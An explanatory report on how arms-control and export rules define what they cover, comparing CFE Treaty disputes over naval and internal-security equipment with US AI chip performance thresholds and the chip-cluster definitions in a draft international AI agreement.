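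The parties had disputes in fewer than 50 of the 2,500 inspections. American teams declared seven ambiguities at ordinary site inspections during the three main years of reductions, all concerning access to parts of military sites in Belarus, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*. Inspectors recorded an ambiguity at an ordinary inspection in their report, but it did not change which weapons counted under the treaty. At Marina Gorka in Belarus, for instance, Lt. Colonel Thomas Fiser declared an ambiguity after his escorts closed off part of the facility, then inspected 240 limited weapons.

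None of the seven was about equipment inside a helicopter or trainer. That is weak evidence that states converted their aircraft properly, because American teams led only about 50 ordinary and challenge inspections in those years, and it is unclear how many of the sites had certified aircraft.

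## Equipment held by navies and internal security forces

Inspectors could tell whether a helicopter counted toward the treaty's limits by looking inside it, but whether some other weapons counted depended on who owned them. A fighter might count if the air force flew it but not if the navy did, and the same model of armored personnel carrier might count in an army battalion but not in a police unit.

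Much of the dispute came from the mandate for the talks, which the participating states agreed on January 10, 1989. It covered conventional forces "based on land" between the Atlantic and the Urals and excluded naval forces. The mandate clearly covered army tanks and excluded destroyers, but some navies also had bombers that flew from coastal airfields, and their marines had tanks. This equipment was both naval and based on land, so each side could cite the mandate to support its position.

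The exclusion suited NATO, which relied on its navies to bring reinforcements across the Atlantic and had consistently resisted naval arms control. The Soviet Union later cited the exclusion to argue that thousands of ground weapons were exempt.

### Naval aircraft based on land

The first dispute was about aircraft. According to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, the Soviet Union had reassigned about 500 land-based combat aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty could not limit them because it did not apply to naval forces. The Soviet High Command saw these aircraft as a counterweight to those on NATO's carriers.

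NATO replied that a fighter with naval insignia painted on its tail and wings was just as useful in an offensive. If 500 aircraft could be removed from the count this way, nothing would stop Moscow from removing more.

Both arguments had merit. A large American carrier had about 80 aircraft and could sail within range of Soviet territory, so Moscow had some reason to want an allowance. But an allowance without a limit would have made the ceiling on combat aircraft meaningless.

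Moscow at first wanted to limit carrier aircraft too. NATO refused because the carriers operated outside the treaty's area and a limit on their aircraft would have implied a commitment to naval arms control. The two sides settled the matter in New York in early October 1990, when Moscow dropped this demand and NATO accepted a separate allowance for land-based naval aircraft, according to the Senate report hosted by FAS.

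The terms are in the *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990), which the 22 states made on the day they signed the treaty:

- Each group of states could have at most 430 permanently land-based naval combat aircraft, and no single state more than 400.
- Types designed as maritime patrol aircraft did not count toward these limits.
- No state could have permanently land-based attack helicopters in its naval forces.

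The limits took effect 40 months after the treaty entered into force. They were political commitments "outside the framework of the Treaty", so a state that exceeded them would not have breached a legal obligation.

The declaration limits any one state to 400 of the 430 aircraft but does not otherwise divide them among countries. If the Soviet Union used its full 400, its five allies could hold only 30 between them. No NATO member came close to 400. The largest holder in the alliance was probably the German navy, which had bought just over 100 Tornado strike aircraft. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* concludes that the declaration in reality applied only to the Soviet Union.

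The allowance let Moscow have about 8 percent more combat aircraft than the 5,150 otherwise allowed for any single state. But it covered about 100 fewer aircraft than the Soviet Union had reassigned. To comply, Moscow would have had to return the excess to the air force, where they would count toward the limit, move them out of the treaty area, or get rid of them.

Aircraft of the same type could count toward different limits, or none, depending on which service flew them and where they were based. The German air force and navy both flew the strike version of the Tornado from bases on land. An air force Tornado counted toward NATO's limit of 6,800 combat aircraft, while a navy Tornado counted only toward the separate limit of 430 land-based naval aircraft. An American F/A-18 counted toward the 6,800 if it belonged to the Spanish air force, but toward neither limit if it belonged to the US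 Navy and flew from a carrier in the Mediterranean.

Whether a naval aircraft counted toward the limit of 430 still depended on its design. The American P-3 Orion could fire guided missiles at ships, but it was designed to patrol the sea, so a navy could have any number of them. A naval Tu-22M bomber, which also attacked ships, counted toward the limit.

The ban on naval attack helicopters was probably meant to close a loophole before anyone used it. The Soviet Union was close to its national limit, and its navy would have been a convenient place to put extra helicopters. The ban did not affect helicopters that operated from ships. It was less clear whether the ban covered Germany's naval Sea Kings, some of which carried antiship missiles and flew from a base in Kiel, because they were attack helicopters only if an antiship missile counted as an "air-to-ground" weapon.

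### The counting rule in Article III

No such declaration covered tanks, other armored vehicles or artillery. For these, the parties had only the treaty's main counting rule. Article III applies the ceilings to all weapons in the five categories within the area of application, with seven exceptions. A weapon did not count if it was:

- still in production, including factory testing
- in use only for research and development
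- part of a historical collection
- out of service and awaiting disposal
- awaiting export, or undergoing refurbishment for it
- an armored combat vehicle or multi-purpose attack helicopter held by an internal security force
- in transit for up to seven days between two places outside the area

Each exception had to be consistent with the state's normal practices, so a government could not suddenly declare 500 tanks a museum collection. If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two consecutive annual reports, the other states could ask it to explain in the Joint Consultative Group. Article IX also capped weapons awaiting disposal at 250 or 1 percent of the state's holdings, whichever was greater.

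Most of the exceptions depend on what is happening to a weapon, such as whether it is being produced or exported. Only the exception for internal security forces depends on what kind of organization holds the weapon, and that exception does not mention navies.

### Three army divisions in the navy

When the parties exchanged data at the signing, the Soviet Union left more than 6,000 ground weapons out of its count. They belonged to its naval infantry (marines), coastal defense forces, Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defense units and internal security forces, and to DOSAAF, a society that trained civilians in military skills. The Soviet army had transferred three motorized rifle divisions to the naval infantry and the coastal defense forces, a new branch of the navy.

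In February 1991 Moscow agreed to count DOSAAF's weapons and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. It still refused to count almost 5,500 others:

| Holder | Battle tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defense forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defense units | 0 | 18 | 0 |
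| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

The Soviet Union had declared 63,870 ground weapons, not including these, so the omission was between 8 and 9 percent. Western governments worried more about the precedent than the number. The Congressional Budget Office warned, in a memorandum printed with *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, that the Soviet position would exempt land-based naval units in general. An army could then have moved more divisions to the coastal defense forces whenever it wanted more tanks.

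According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's summary, Moscow read the treaty as excluding all naval forces. The United States, its allies and all the Eastern European states replied that every ground weapon permanently based in the treaty's area counted unless the treaty listed an exception.

The Soviet reading had some support. The treaty's preamble describes the parties as "guided by" the 1989 mandate, which excluded naval forces. The declaration on naval aircraft is also hard to reconcile with the other side's reading. If Article III covered all naval equipment on land, the German navy's Tornados should have counted toward the 6,800 limit, and a political promise outside the treaty could hardly have exempted them.

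But the declaration supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because the negotiators had written special terms for naval aircraft and none for naval tanks. They had also agreed during the talks that naval infantry units would be open only to challenge inspections, which a state could refuse. They would not have needed that arrangement if naval infantry had been outside the treaty. Together with the plain wording of Article III, this makes the Soviet reading hard to defend.

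Moscow had a different argument for the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. It classified their armored vehicles as internal security equipment. Guarding missiles is a security job, but Article III exempts vehicles only if the organization that holds them is "designed and structured" for internal security in peacetime. The Strategic Rocket Forces fit that description poorly because their main purpose was to launch nuclear weapons.

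The Joint Consultative Group met almost every month from late November 1990 but could not resolve the dispute. In December the chief American negotiator, R. James Woolsey, flew to Moscow, where the Soviet defense minister, Dmitriy Yazov, told him that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. Woolsey answered that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" Harahan and Kuhn use the phrase as the title of another section of their history.

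The other signatories had better leverage outside the group, because the treaty could not enter into force until every signatory had ratified it. On February 14, 1991, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. A month later, the British government told Parliament that it and its allies did not accept the Soviet claim, according to Hansard (1991).

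The breakthrough came in May, when President Mikhail Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, to Washington with new proposals. Popadiuk (1991) reported in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* that Moiseyev met Bush for about 15 minutes on May 21. The two foreign ministers worked out a solution in Lisbon on June 1. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two powers were settling a 22-nation treaty between themselves.

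### The statements of June 14, 1991

The 22 signatories held an extraordinary conference in Vienna on June 14. There the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) set out new obligations, and the other 21 governments each accepted them in an identical statement. All the statements were legally binding for as long as the treaty lasted.

The Soviet Union agreed to keep the equipment of its naval infantry and coastal defense forces at or below the numbers in the table. It also had to keep its total holdings, including that equipment, within its national limits, just as if the equipment had counted toward them. The limit for tanks was 13,150, so if the two forces had 933, the rest of the Soviet armed forces in the area could have no more than 12,217. If the navy gave up 100 tanks, the army could have 100 more.

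To make that room, the Soviet Union had to cut 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces in addition to its existing reduction liability. The cuts were less severe than the totals suggest:

- Of the armored combat vehicles, 753 were MT-LBs that Moscow only had to turn into look-alikes.
- Moscow had to destroy or convert only half of the other weapons inside the treaty area. It could move the rest beyond the Urals and eliminate an equal number there.
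- The other parties could check the eliminations beyond the Urals by satellite but had no right to send inspectors.

American lawyers pointed out that half of the 933 tanks would be 466.5. The Soviet negotiators thought it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to eliminate 467 inside the treaty area.

The 1,701 armored vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces stayed outside the ceilings, but Moscow accepted that number as a cap and promised that all would be personnel carriers. The American side had reason to agree because it worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union became less stable.

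The drafters chose wording that let each side keep its reading of Article III. The Soviet government took on the obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". Its statement describes the disputed weapons as equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" rather than equipment "limited by the Treaty". According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, the drafters invented the first phrase to avoid the question of whether the treaty limited naval tanks. The Soviet government also promised "separate" information on the naval units, in the same detail as for the army, which let it maintain that those units were not part of its conventional armed forces.

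Inspections were the weakest part of the compromise. A state that refused a challenge inspection had to give reasonable assurance that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty. Under its own interpretation of the treaty, the Soviet Union could have given that assurance about a base that held naval tanks. The statement therefore required "effective verification" of the naval units. Soviet negotiators said that systematic refusals would violate this duty, but they kept the right to refuse in exceptional cases involving national security.

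Section VI of the statement addressed future disputes by providing that all land-based weapons in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the statement, the treaty or the declaration on naval aircraft provided otherwise. The 18 civil defense vehicles therefore counted, because no exception covered them. The section also gave the exemption for naval aircraft a legal basis it had lacked, because a binding document now recognized it.

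The West got nearly everything it wanted on the number of weapons, while Moscow kept its divisions in the navy and away from ordinary inspections. This was a good deal for the other signatories because the army could no longer keep an extra tank by moving one to the navy.

Moscow made a separate political pledge the same day about weapons it had moved beyond the Urals before signing the treaty. Their location excluded them from the count, regardless of who held them.

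### Internal security forces

The treaty exempted some equipment of internal security forces. Many European countries had forces of this kind, such as France's Gendarmerie and the Soviet Interior Ministry's troops, which used armored vehicles against riots or armed groups at home. Counting those vehicles toward the treaty's limits would have made governments choose between vehicles for policing and vehicles for defense.

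The exemption did not cover everything these forces might own:

| Equipment held by internal security forces | Counted toward the ceilings |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks, artillery, combat aircraft, specialized attack helicopters | Yes |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | Only those above 1,000 per state |
| Personnel carriers, heavy armament combat vehicles, multi-purpose attack helicopters | No |

Article XII allowed a state to keep up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles in its internal security forces without counting them toward its treaty limit. A state with 1,300 therefore had to count 300. Capping the exemption made sense because a state could have used an unlimited one to hide the vehicles of several divisions. A state could keep no more than 600 of the exempt vehicles in the flank zone, which ran from Norway and the Leningrad area in the north to Turkey and the Caucasus in the south.

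It is harder to see why the negotiators set no number for heavy armament combat vehicles, which have larger guns. A government could in theory have given its interior troops 2,000 PT-76 light tanks without counting any of them. Article XII requires states to keep these forces from acquiring more combat capability than they need for internal security, but it gives no way to measure that need.

The allowance also applied to each state separately, and eight successor states joined the treaty after the Soviet Union broke up. Four of them, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, lay wholly in the flank zone, so the lower limit of 600 would have applied to each. If all eight had claimed the maximum allowed, together they could have kept 6,400 uncounted infantry fighting vehicles, compared with the Soviet Union's 1,000.

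A state that moved infantry fighting vehicles from its army to an internal security force had to notify the other treaty members by the day the change took effect, but it did not have to do so for personnel carriers. Inspectors could visit the new owners only through challenge inspections. Armenia's transfer of infantry fighting vehicles in 2000 was therefore an easy way to get under its national share, and it was lawful as long as the new owner really was an internal security force.

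Lunev, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, made a much larger accusation in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. He wrote in late 1995 that an American counterpart had advised Moiseyev to move the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, and that Russia's interior troops had since gained thousands of tanks, artillery pieces and other weapons that were exempt from the treaty's limits. The story is doubtful because Article III never exempted tanks or artillery held by such forces, and Moscow had accepted this three months before Moiseyev's trip. Lunev's own article also mentions a coastal defense division that still belonged to the Black Sea Fleet in 1995.

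### The same vehicle with different owners

The BTR-80 personnel carrier shows how the rules differed after June 1991:

| Soviet owner | Counted toward the ceiling | Limit on the owner's vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Yes | The national share |
| Naval infantry | In effect, because Moscow had to leave room for it | 753 armored combat vehicles |
| Coastal defense forces | In effect, for the same reason | 972 armored combat vehicles |
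| Strategic Rocket Forces | No | 1,701 personnel carriers |
| Interior Ministry troops | No | None |

The rule for naval infantry and coastal defense forces was the hardest to abuse, because moving a vehicle from one service to another did not change how many the Soviet Union could have in total. For naval aircraft and the Strategic Rocket Forces, the parties accepted some uncounted equipment but capped it. A state can still gain by moving weapons into an uncounted category until it reaches the cap, but the other parties know the most they can face. Personnel carriers exempted for internal security forces were neither counted nor capped, so the parties had to rely on governments to be honest about what those forces were for.

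Counting weapons "irrespective of assignment" also did not settle which country had to count them. In 1995 Russia and Ukraine had still not agreed how to divide the Black Sea Fleet, whose coastal defense division and marine brigade were in Crimea. Ukraine had announced that it would meet its limits by the November deadline, but Lunev pointed out that the fleet's weapons on Ukrainian territory technically put the country over those limits.

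## Performance thresholds for AI chips in US export controls

Numerical thresholds determine which AI chips US export controls cover, much as limits on weight and caliber determined which weapons the CFE Treaty covered. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has set these thresholds since October 2022, mainly to keep China from training advanced AI models for military use. The American company Nvidia designs most of the affected chips.

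A company generally needs a license to export a controlled chip. The bureau refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve one under case-by-case review. The technical thresholds are in category 3A090 of the department's control list. They also apply to most advanced chips made abroad, including those the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia, because the factories use American technology.

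### How to calculate a chip's performance

The bureau's main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits*

An operation here is a multiplication or an addition, and AI models consist mostly of these two. The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number. Many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the length makes the two speeds comparable. Nvidia's A100, a data center chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones:

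- 312 × 16 = 4,992
- 624 × 8 = 4,992

If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. The bureau's formula uses the chip's theoretical peak speed when processing every number, including zeros. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, so exporters have to be careful about which figure they use.

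The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Only silicon with modern transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon with older transistors.

### The 2022 rule and the A800

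The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contained the first version of 3A090. That version covered chips whose speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 on the first measure and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the bureau evidently set the thresholds to cover it.

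The second criterion, interconnect speed, made technical sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle part of the time.

A company could get below the threshold by reducing only the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Within weeks of the controls, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it also cut the link speed of its next data center chip, the H100, to make the H800 for China. Both Chinese versions kept the full processing speed of the originals.

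The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

The bureau replaced the criteria a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some uncontrolled chips had turned out to be nearly as useful for training AI models as the controlled ones. The new version dropped interconnect speed, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identifies as the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. (In the same document, the bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the interconnect parameter, but the new thresholds do not include it.)

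The 2023 rule also introduced and defined the term TPP. Companies had complained that the 2022 text did not define "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition.

The new thresholds combined TPP with performance density:

| TPP | Controlled under 3A090.b if density is | Controlled under 3A090.a if density is |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | – | Any value |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
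| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| Under 1,600 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Paragraph .a covered the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covered weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. Exporters could send .b chips to China without a license if they notified the bureau in advance and it did not object.

The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 200 square millimeters of silicon would be far below the TPP threshold of 4,800, but three of them together would outperform an A100 and use less silicon. Paragraph .a covers this chip because its density is 10.

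A chip with a TPP of 2,000 would need an area of more than 625 square millimeters to fall outside the thresholds. A state-of-the-art chip of that size could perform many times better, so the rule made any exempt data center chip an expensive way to buy computing power.

Nvidia still designed chips to stay within the new limits. Its main product for China became the H20, which used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the processing speed disabled. According to widely published specifications, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Two smaller chips, the L20 and the L2, also stayed within the limits. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, while the L2 had a higher density but a TPP of about 1,540.

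The next table applies both versions of the thresholds to six Nvidia chips, including some released after the 2022 thresholds had lapsed. The figures are rounded from published specifications, except for the H200's speed, which comes from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data center contractor Introl.

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
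|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 1,800 | Controlled | Controlled |

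The 2022 version of the controls was weak. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a license, even though it had more than three times the processing performance of the A100, which needed one.

The government announced the 2023 rule on October 17 with a 30-day delay, but six days later it told Nvidia that the requirement for the company's data center chips applied immediately. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold to enable AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. The H20 still remained legal to export for another 16 months.

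### Gaming cards and the data center test

Graphics cards for video games use much the same technology as AI chips, and the best ones would have exceeded the 2023 thresholds. The bureau therefore exempted chips that were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and had a TPP below 4,800. It wanted to keep the thresholds from covering more consumer chips as those chips improved.

The rule's exemption for gaming chips stops at a TPP of 4,800. It therefore excludes some high-end gaming chips, as the law firm Baker McKenzie says, and controls others, as CSET says. In 2023, the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card, was its only one above that threshold.

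| Nvidia product | Sold for | Approximate TPP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Data centers | 1,940 | Controlled |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,570 | Exempt |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,290 | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,710 | Exempt |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | Controlled |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,750 | Exempt |

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same chip design. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, has about a third more processing performance, but only the L4 is controlled, because Nvidia sells it for data centers and its performance density is about 6.6.

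A seller can easily apply a test based on marketing, but the test doesn't restrict how buyers use the chip. Nvidia's software license forbids running gaming cards in data centers, which helps the company show that it doesn't market them for that use, but Nvidia can do little about a customer in China who ignores the license. In late 2023, news outlets reported that Chinese workshops were moving RTX 4090 processors onto new boards with cooling systems suited to servers.

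The exemption is still defensible because gaming cards have less memory than data center chips and no fast links to one another. This makes them a poor choice for training large models, though they are more useful for running small ones.

The bigger problem is that the performance threshold is fixed while gaming cards keep improving. The RTX 4090 was barely above it, and its successor is 40 percent above. Nvidia responded both times with a slower "D" version for China, one 2 percent below the threshold and the other 1 percent below. Unless the bureau raises the threshold, ordinary gaming cards will eventually exceed it too, but raising it would make more capable chips available to anyone willing to put them in a server.

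The controls also depend on the kind of machine a chip is in. A general-purpose computer with a single 3A090 chip is itself controlled, and the bureau rejected a request to exempt such computers. But it does not count DNA sequencing machines, network security appliances or telecommunications routers as computers for this purpose, even if they contain a powerful chip.

Contract chipmakers have more trouble applying the data center test than Nvidia does, because they may not know how a customer will market its design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore requires chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centers. They can overcome the presumption in a few specified ways, for instance if the bureau has approved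 the designer.

### The H20 and the reversals of 2025

The outgoing Biden administration also issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

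In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 without changing 3A090, by informing Nvidia in a letter that it needed a license to export the chip to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell.

A letter is much faster than a new regulation, and this one covered the chip that the published thresholds had missed. But a letter applies only to the company that receives it, and neither the government nor Nvidia published the figures, so other companies could not look up the new threshold.

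The policy did not last. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few were sold. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, and AMD's MI325X. The government would receive a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

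### The 2026 rule on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the new policy law in January 2026. It left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, so the H200 still needs a license. But it moved license applications for chips going to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chips have both a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

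The bureau seems to have based these limits on an existing product, as it did in 2022. AMD lists the MI325X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 20,900, with a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is further below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both.

The rule makes it hard for a company to design a new chip just under the line. The policy applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, and the applicant must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. A company's total exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half of its shipments of the same chip to American customers, so the limit for a chip sold only in China, like the H20, is zero.

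Applicants also have to show that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The Senate had passed a similar measure in October 2025, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Congress left it out of the final defense bill that December.

An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample of its own choosing, and must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. Before this requirement, the system depended mainly on manufacturers' own figures.

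Oddly, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for chips it installs in China, but its subsidiary in another country still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. The bureau may have worried more about chips whose location it couldn't easily check, although it didn't give that reason in the rule.

The change has had little effect on supply so far. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licenses but deliveries were negligible, and that both Washington and Beijing were scrutinizing the trade. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

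### The rules in December 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a foreign data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised this problem in 2023 and asked for comments on it. It acted on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The new rule requires a license to export controlled chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

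Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That is equal to:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 = about 2,400 A100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s

Data centers that are networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by putting 500 H200s in each of several linked buildings. A center that starts serving Chinese companies after it receives the chips also needs a license. Those that had already started have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the systems that online stores and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

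The same rule added license requirements for five countries where the department sees a high risk of resale to China, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The position for chips above the 3A090 thresholds is now roughly as follows:

| Export | Treatment |
|---|---|
| To China, under both January 2026 limits | License, case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| To China, at or above either limit | License, presumption of denial |
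| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, unless the buyer is an American-headquartered company and the exporter reports the sale |
| To a data center anywhere that gives companies from embargoed countries more than 12,000,000 TPP | License, case-by-case review |

The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and the method for adding linked data centers together.

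### Memory bandwidth and other objections

Performance thresholds are practical because a company can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications before selling it, even if the chip didn't exist when the bureau wrote the rule. Controlling chips by their use would be harder, since a processor used to design medicines can also be used to develop missiles. The bureau argued in 2023 that China's policy of merging military and civilian technology made it much harder for exporters to identify purely civilian sales.

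The most serious criticism is that TPP does not account for memory. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new word or part of a word. With few users, the chip often spends more time reading than calculating.

A language model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it to produce each token (a small piece of text) for a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 48. By this measure the H20 is almost 20 percent faster than the H100, although its TPP is only 15 percent as high.

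The example favors the H20 because a data center usually serves many users at once. The chip can then read each weight once and use it for all of them, so processing speed matters more. Processing speed also matters more in most training, which was the bureau's main concern in 2023. On that basis, leaving the H20 uncontrolled was reasonable. But this argument weakened as developers began to use models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and to train models on large amounts of their own output.

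Regulators have partly accepted the criticism. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast type used in AI chips. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build equivalent chips, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with the memory already installed. The letter of April 2025 stopped those sales, and the January 2026 rule includes a published limit on memory bandwidth. Category 3A090 still has no such limit for processors, so a new chip with the H20's specifications would fall outside its thresholds.

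Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's theoretical performance. AMD's MI325X has a TPP about 30 percent higher than that of Nvidia's H200, but many developers prefer the H200 because Nvidia's software uses the hardware more effectively. A measure based on real tasks would be more accurate, but the results would depend on the task, the software and the testers' skill, and a manufacturer could dispute every one. A crude number that everyone calculates the same way is probably better for a legal threshold.

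Some companies objected in 2023 that the controls would help Chinese suppliers by removing their American competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that this could happen and promised to adjust the controls as needed. In 2026, Kessler made a related argument for the opposite policy, saying in a bureau statement that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The two administrations used the same measure of chip performance but disagreed about how much performance China should be able to buy.

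## Definitions of covered chips in proposed AI agreements, compared with the CFE Treaty

American export controls classify a chip before its maker sells it abroad. An international agreement on AI would also have to cover chips that companies and governments already own, much as the CFE Treaty had to cover tanks already in Europe. Several research groups have drafted such agreements or worked out how states could verify compliance, but no government has adopted one.

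The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and keeps most AI chips in monitored data centers.

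### Chips and clusters in the draft agreement

The draft defines AI chips by their function and clusters by a numerical threshold. An AI chip is a specialized chip designed primarily for AI computations, though the term "may also include" other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI. The draft leaves a more precise definition to a future annex.

Under the draft, owners could keep a few AI chips without monitoring. The main duties would apply to a "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 Nvidia H100s. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, which the draft sets at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In export-control units, that is a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16 = 15,824.

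Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so two hobbyists would not form a cluster just by being online.

The drafters give five examples of covered clusters, including "every supercomputer" and three servers in one building with eight H100s each. Two of those servers would have exactly 16 H100s, which would not exceed the threshold. Adding the third would bring all 24 chips under the agreement.

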